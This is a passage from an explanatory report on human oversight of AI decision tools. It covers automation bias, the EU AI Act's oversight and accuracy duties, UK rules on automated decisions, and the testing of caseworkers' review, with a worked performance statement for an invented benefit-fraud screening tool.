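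The researchers calibrated the AI using about 42,000 statements with known answers. They sorted its raw scores into 200 bands and calculated the share of true statements in each. To get such data, a benefit office would have to check a random sample of all its claims, and repeat the check when the tool or the claimants change. In Yorke's experiment, a new set-up alone could greatly change how many cases went to people.

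Cut-offs that maximise accuracy can also be wrong for a rare problem. A claim that the benefit tool flags has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, and the fact-checking rule treats anything below 33% as a confident "no". If the office used this rule, it would automatically clear every flagged claim and catch no fraud. It would need to set the cut-offs by the harm each kind of error causes. Agarwal and colleagues say that their method allows for other aims, but they tested it only for accuracy.

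People have less to do when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right by itself. The researchers estimate that with the best division of work, 13.9% of statements would go to people and accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates are based on how lay people responded to the older AI, and they may not hold for staff who have information that the AI lacks.

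### Which measures have the best evidence

Dividing the work has the strongest evidence, because the researchers predicted its benefit from one large experiment and confirmed it in another. But it needs well-calibrated scores, and the experiments covered only one task. Keeping the two judgments separate has the next strongest evidence. It did better in all ten data sets, some of which involved doctors, but those results were only calculated from existing answers.

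Making people think before they see the advice ranks third. In one experiment it had a large effect when the advice was wrong, but no overall benefit. Warnings come next. Researchers have tested them more often, but the results are inconsistent, and in the recruitment experiment people checked more without choosing better. The evidence for practice with feedback is also mixed, and it depends on what people practise. Planted cases are useful for measuring reviewers' performance but have not been shown to improve it. Reminding people of their responsibility and splitting up an overall score come last, since neither improved decisions in the recruitment experiment.

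## What the law asks of overseers and what the evidence implies

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and requires the companies that make them to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Experiments on warnings have had mixed results, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy. The effectiveness of oversight therefore depends largely on the law's other requirements.

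### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, who use it. In the invented benefit tool example, the vendor is the provider and the benefit office is the deployer. Yorke points out that a public body that builds its own tool on a purchased model may be both.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions that the deployer can understand. These must give the system's level of accuracy, the measures used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the result. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret the output. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and adds that accuracy must be "appropriate" and stay consistent throughout the system's life.

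Neither article specifies a performance measure, so a vendor could declare that the benefit tool is 94.95% accurate, or that it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the office still wouldn't know that most flags are false. Under the clause about foreseeable circumstances, a vendor that quotes a precision from a test in which half the claims were fraudulent would arguably have to add that the figure will be much lower where fraud is rare. But the articles don't mention base rates, so this requirement would depend on a regulator or court accepting that reading.

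The European Commission's *Article 14* covers oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
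- stop the system

For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places, the law also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. An office could use those logs to count how often staff overrule the tool, though six months may be too short to learn which claims were fraudulent.

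The article doesn't define "necessary competence". A caseworker with 20 years' experience of benefit claims is competent in the ordinary sense but may still read a sensitivity of 90% as a 90% chance of fraud.

### When the duties start

None of these four articles applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the official text). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendments did not change the wording of the four articles, but they allow the European Commission to limit some requirements for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well.

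Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefit office that buys a tool in 2026 and leaves it unchanged therefore has more than three years to comply, while a private employer that does the same with a hiring tool may never have to.

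Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Under the Act's wording since July, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An office could probably satisfy this duty with a course that left some of its staff unable to interpret a flag.

### Automation bias as a legal term

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what it means to write a psychological term into law. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and they found no explanation for this in the drafting history.

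Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law puts the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias in the wrong place. Only the provider explicitly has this duty, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and many of its causes are there too. The provider can change the screen and the instructions but can't shorten the queue, train the staff or give them more time for each claim. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but the law doesn't state it.

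Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they send a notice. The benefit tool's vendor could add the sentence "Users may rely too much on this system" to its manual and say it had complied. They reject this approach because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and nobody can know whether a notice is effective without checking what it does. Vicente and Matute's experiments support them, since the same warning helped much more in one experiment than in another.

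A law that names only automation bias could also push people towards trusting AI too little. A vendor that wants to avoid blame might design its tool to make reviewers doubt every output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this outcome, because a person who wrongly rejects advice at least keeps control of the decision. But that control doesn't help a patient whose disease the doctor misses, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment already gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

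The duty would be hard to enforce because one wrong decision isn't enough to prove that automation bias caused it, and repeating the work as an experiment afterward would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information reviewers received and time stamps showing how long they spent on each decision.

A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from other researchers in which a hiring tool's provider treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an employer could reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one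 person. If the overseer accepts the tool's list, it isn't clear that they missed an error.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main proposal is that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act's general duties should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including under-reliance. They also want the standards to bind deployers as well as providers. Referring to current research would let the requirements change with the evidence, but they acknowledge that it would also bring disagreements among researchers into court.

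### When a person's decision counts as automated

UK data protection law has a different test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If the decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act requires that the person be given information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

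These rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as more permissive than the old rules, which generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions.

The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful". Anyone applying the term must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. Under a working test in legal commentary published by Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect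 and have the authority to change the outcome.

Authority isn't enough to make a review effective. Vicente and Matute's participants were free to reject the AI's verdicts, but they still accepted many of the wrong ones.

The distinction matters to claimants because these safeguards apply only to automated decisions. A caseworker might have full authority over flagged claims but approve nearly every flag after a glance. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant gets neither a careful review nor the safeguards, though other routes of appeal may exist.

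The EU's data protection law has a similar provision, and the EU's highest court has interpreted it in a way that partly closes this gap. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the court asked whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions under data protection law.

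An office can check its own records for this. If caseworkers stopped payment on 550 of the 585 claims flagged by the benefit tool, at least 460 of those decisions would be wrong, and the tool would in effect be making the decisions.

### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight required. Green reviewed 41 of these policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The policies also make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by saying that a person checks every decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

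In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, supports the second part of the argument. It reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that the human reduces AI's risks. It calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

The article imagines a hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Doctors would find it hard to improve on DocBot's accuracy by overruling it. If each diagnosis is a yes or no and DocBot and the doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and DocBot will be right in 18 of those cases. To improve on DocBot, the doctor would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

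People don't seem to be that discriminating. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. At those rates, a doctor working with DocBot would be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than DocBot alone.

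The benefit tool is very different, because most of its flags are wrong and a caseworker can often check whether a flag is right. Without the caseworker, 495 honest people would lose their payments. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the AI is more accurate than its reviewers and they have no information of their own. Oversight has also worked in practice. In-Mind cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice.

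A person can also do things that no accuracy figure measures, such as listening to a claimant's explanation and taking responsibility for the result. These are good reasons to keep someone involved, but only if that person can explain or change the decision. In-Mind warns that patients may place more trust in a diagnosis because they assume the doctor understands it, even when the doctor understands the reasoning of DocBot, the AI system, no better than they do.

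Sterz and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer must have enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. In the benefit office, this means a caseworker who can release a payment, can open the file and knows how often flags are right, is alert enough to use that knowledge, and wants to find mistakes more than to clear the queue.

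The AI Act's rules on authority, interpretation and overriding cover overseers' power to intervene and access to facts fairly well. Overseers' alertness and intentions depend more on their workload and on how managers judge them. For example, a caseworker whose manager counts only closed cases has little reason to look for the tool's errors. The Act largely leaves workload and staff evaluation to the deployer, apart from the general duty to provide "necessary support".

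Green's position is closer to that of Sterz and colleagues than it may seem. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and then to seek public approval. The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues help explain why a form of oversight might fail, but an office still has to find out whether it does.

### What official documents leave open

Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions was half of a larger study. The other half reviewed 37 documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, that set out how public bodies should check AI. They include the AI Act, but many are non-binding guidance.

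Under both sets of documents, organisations are expected to test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes, and have people review outputs when the stakes are high. The documents mostly don't specify the details.

| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures and the pass mark? | The public body; guidance gives examples | The provider |
| Must the system give stable answers? | Guidance recommends repeating the same prompt | The AI Act requires consistent performance but names no measure |
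| Which outputs should a person review? | It depends on the use and on how uncertain the output is | It depends on the risk and the context |
| When must an office stop using the tool? | Guidance mentions stopping, but binding rules don't | When it has reason to think the tool presents a risk |

One UK framework's example of a pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If "acceptable" means correctly classified, the benefit tool would pass with 94.95%, but so would a rule that flags nobody.

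Some discretion makes sense, because a tool that sorts letters and a tool that reads scans need different tests. But the organisation that chooses the test often also judges the result. For many of the uses the AI Act lists, providers assess their own systems, and Yorke found no general requirement for an independent body to approve a public office's use of a tool. The passages Yorke examined also did not specifically address leaving disputed cases out of a test, which raised measured accuracy by nine points in the experiment.

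The same UK framework recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot hallucinations, bias and irrelevant answers. This comes close to testing the overseers themselves, but it is only a recommendation.

Yorke analysed the content of the documents, so the review can't show what organisations do. It also left out guidance from individual EU countries. Yorke coded the documents with help from AI and checked every entry, but reports no independent second coding.

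### Testing oversight before relying on it

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval process for high-risk systems. It argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if people couldn't prevent its biases. The final Act does not require these trials. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost.

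A trial of the benefit tool could use closed claims whose outcomes investigators have confirmed. Ordinary caseworkers would judge them at their normal speed. The office would randomly decide whether a caseworker saw the tool's verdict on each claim, then compare the decisions made by caseworkers alone, by caseworkers with the tool, and by the tool alone. It could also mix the claims into everyday work so that staff didn't take special care with them.

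The trial should measure both how many honest claimants the caseworkers clear and how many frauds they confirm.

The pass mark needs as much care as the measure. Because fraud is rare, most of the tool's flags are wrong, and a review that looks accurate can still be inadequate. Suppose caseworkers clear 80% of the honest claims that the tool flags and confirm 90% of the fraudulent ones. Of the 585 flagged claims, they would stop payment on 81 fraudulent ones and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the people who lost their payments would be innocent. To bring that share below 5%, caseworkers would have to clear more than 99% of the honest claims flagged.

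An office should therefore decide, before it sees the results, what effect on claimants would count as failure. It might decide, for example, that the arrangement fails if staff stop more than one honest payment for every ten fraudulent ones. The office should also count it as a failure if caseworkers make better decisions without seeing the tool's verdict. It could then hide the verdict, as DWP does with its advances model, and test again. If caseworkers do no better than the tool alone, their review isn't improving accuracy, and the office would need another reason to keep it.

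A trial needn't take a prohibitive amount of staff time. If each review takes half an hour, 200 claims take 100 hours, which is enough for a rough answer. If caseworkers clear 120 of 150 honest claims, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 73% to 86%. A more serious limit is that some decisions, such as those in the hiring example, have no confirmed right answer. For those, a trial could show how strongly the tool influences people but not whether it improves their decisions. Any result would also become outdated when the tool, the staff or the base rate changed.

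### A performance statement for the benefit tool

The page below shows how an office could report the invented tool's performance to the people who approve it. Its design is based on the evidence in the earlier sections. It is not an official form, and all its figures are made up.

| Benefit-claim screening tool, version 3.1 | It flags claims that score above 70 |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To choose claims for a caseworker to check. A flag alone is not a reason to stop a payment. |
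| **Flagged claims** | Of 10,000 claims, the tool flagged 585. Of these, 90 were fraudulent and 495 were honest. About 15 of every 100 flags are right. |
| **Claims not flagged** | 9,415, of which 10 were fraudulent and 9,405 were honest. |
| **How common fraud is** | 100 of the 10,000 claims (1%). The true share is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. |
| **Source of these counts** | A random sample of claims closed between January and June 2026. Investigators checked every claim, flagged or not. They could not settle another 200 claims, which these counts leave out. |
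| **Rates** | The tool flags 90 of 100 fraudulent claims (90%, sensitivity) and 495 of 9,900 honest claims (5%, false positive rate). |
| **Compared with flagging nobody** | Flagging nobody would be right about 99% of claims but would miss all 100 frauds. The tool is right about 94.95% and misses 10. |
| **What the scores mean** | Above 90: 60 of 160 claims were fraudulent. From 71 to 90: 30 of 425. From 51 to 70: 7 of 1,012. Up to 50: 3 of 8,403. |
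| **Caseworkers' checks** | In a test on closed claims that the tool had flagged, caseworkers cleared 120 of 150 honest claims and confirmed 45 of 50 fraudulent ones. |
| **Expected result** | For every 10,000 claims, caseworkers will stop 81 fraudulent payments and 99 honest ones. |
| **Not tested** | Whether the tool or the caseworkers make more mistakes about some groups of claimants. |
| **Next test** | June 2027, or sooner if the tool, the cut-off or the share of fraud changes. |

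The statement begins with counts of both successes and errors, so readers don't have to calculate how often flags are right. Technical terms appear only in brackets, for readers who want to compare the figures with a vendor's.

A score of 95 looks like a 95% chance of fraud, which is why the row on scores is included. In this example, even claims that score above 90 are more likely to be honest than fraudulent. Replacing each score with the share of claims at that level that are fraudulent would make the scores much better calibrated, at least until the base rate of fraud changed.

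Several rows are based on a short "assurance record" that Yorke proposes for public bodies. It would list the tested version, the cases the evaluator left out, the rule for human review and anything untested. The rows on caseworkers go beyond this record because an approver approves the tool and its reviewers together.

An approver could use the statement to question the cut-off. If the tool flagged only scores above 90, it would flag 60 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones. If caseworkers performed as they did in the test, they would stop 54 fraudulent payments and 20 honest ones. Compared with the current cut-off, 27 more fraudulent claims would get through and 79 fewer honest people would lose their payments. The claims with the highest scores may be harder to judge, so the office should repeat the caseworker test before relying on these figures.

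Nobody has tested this statement either. An office could give it to half of its managers and the vendor's usual data sheet to the other half, then ask both groups how many of 100 flagged claimants are honest and which cut-off they would choose.
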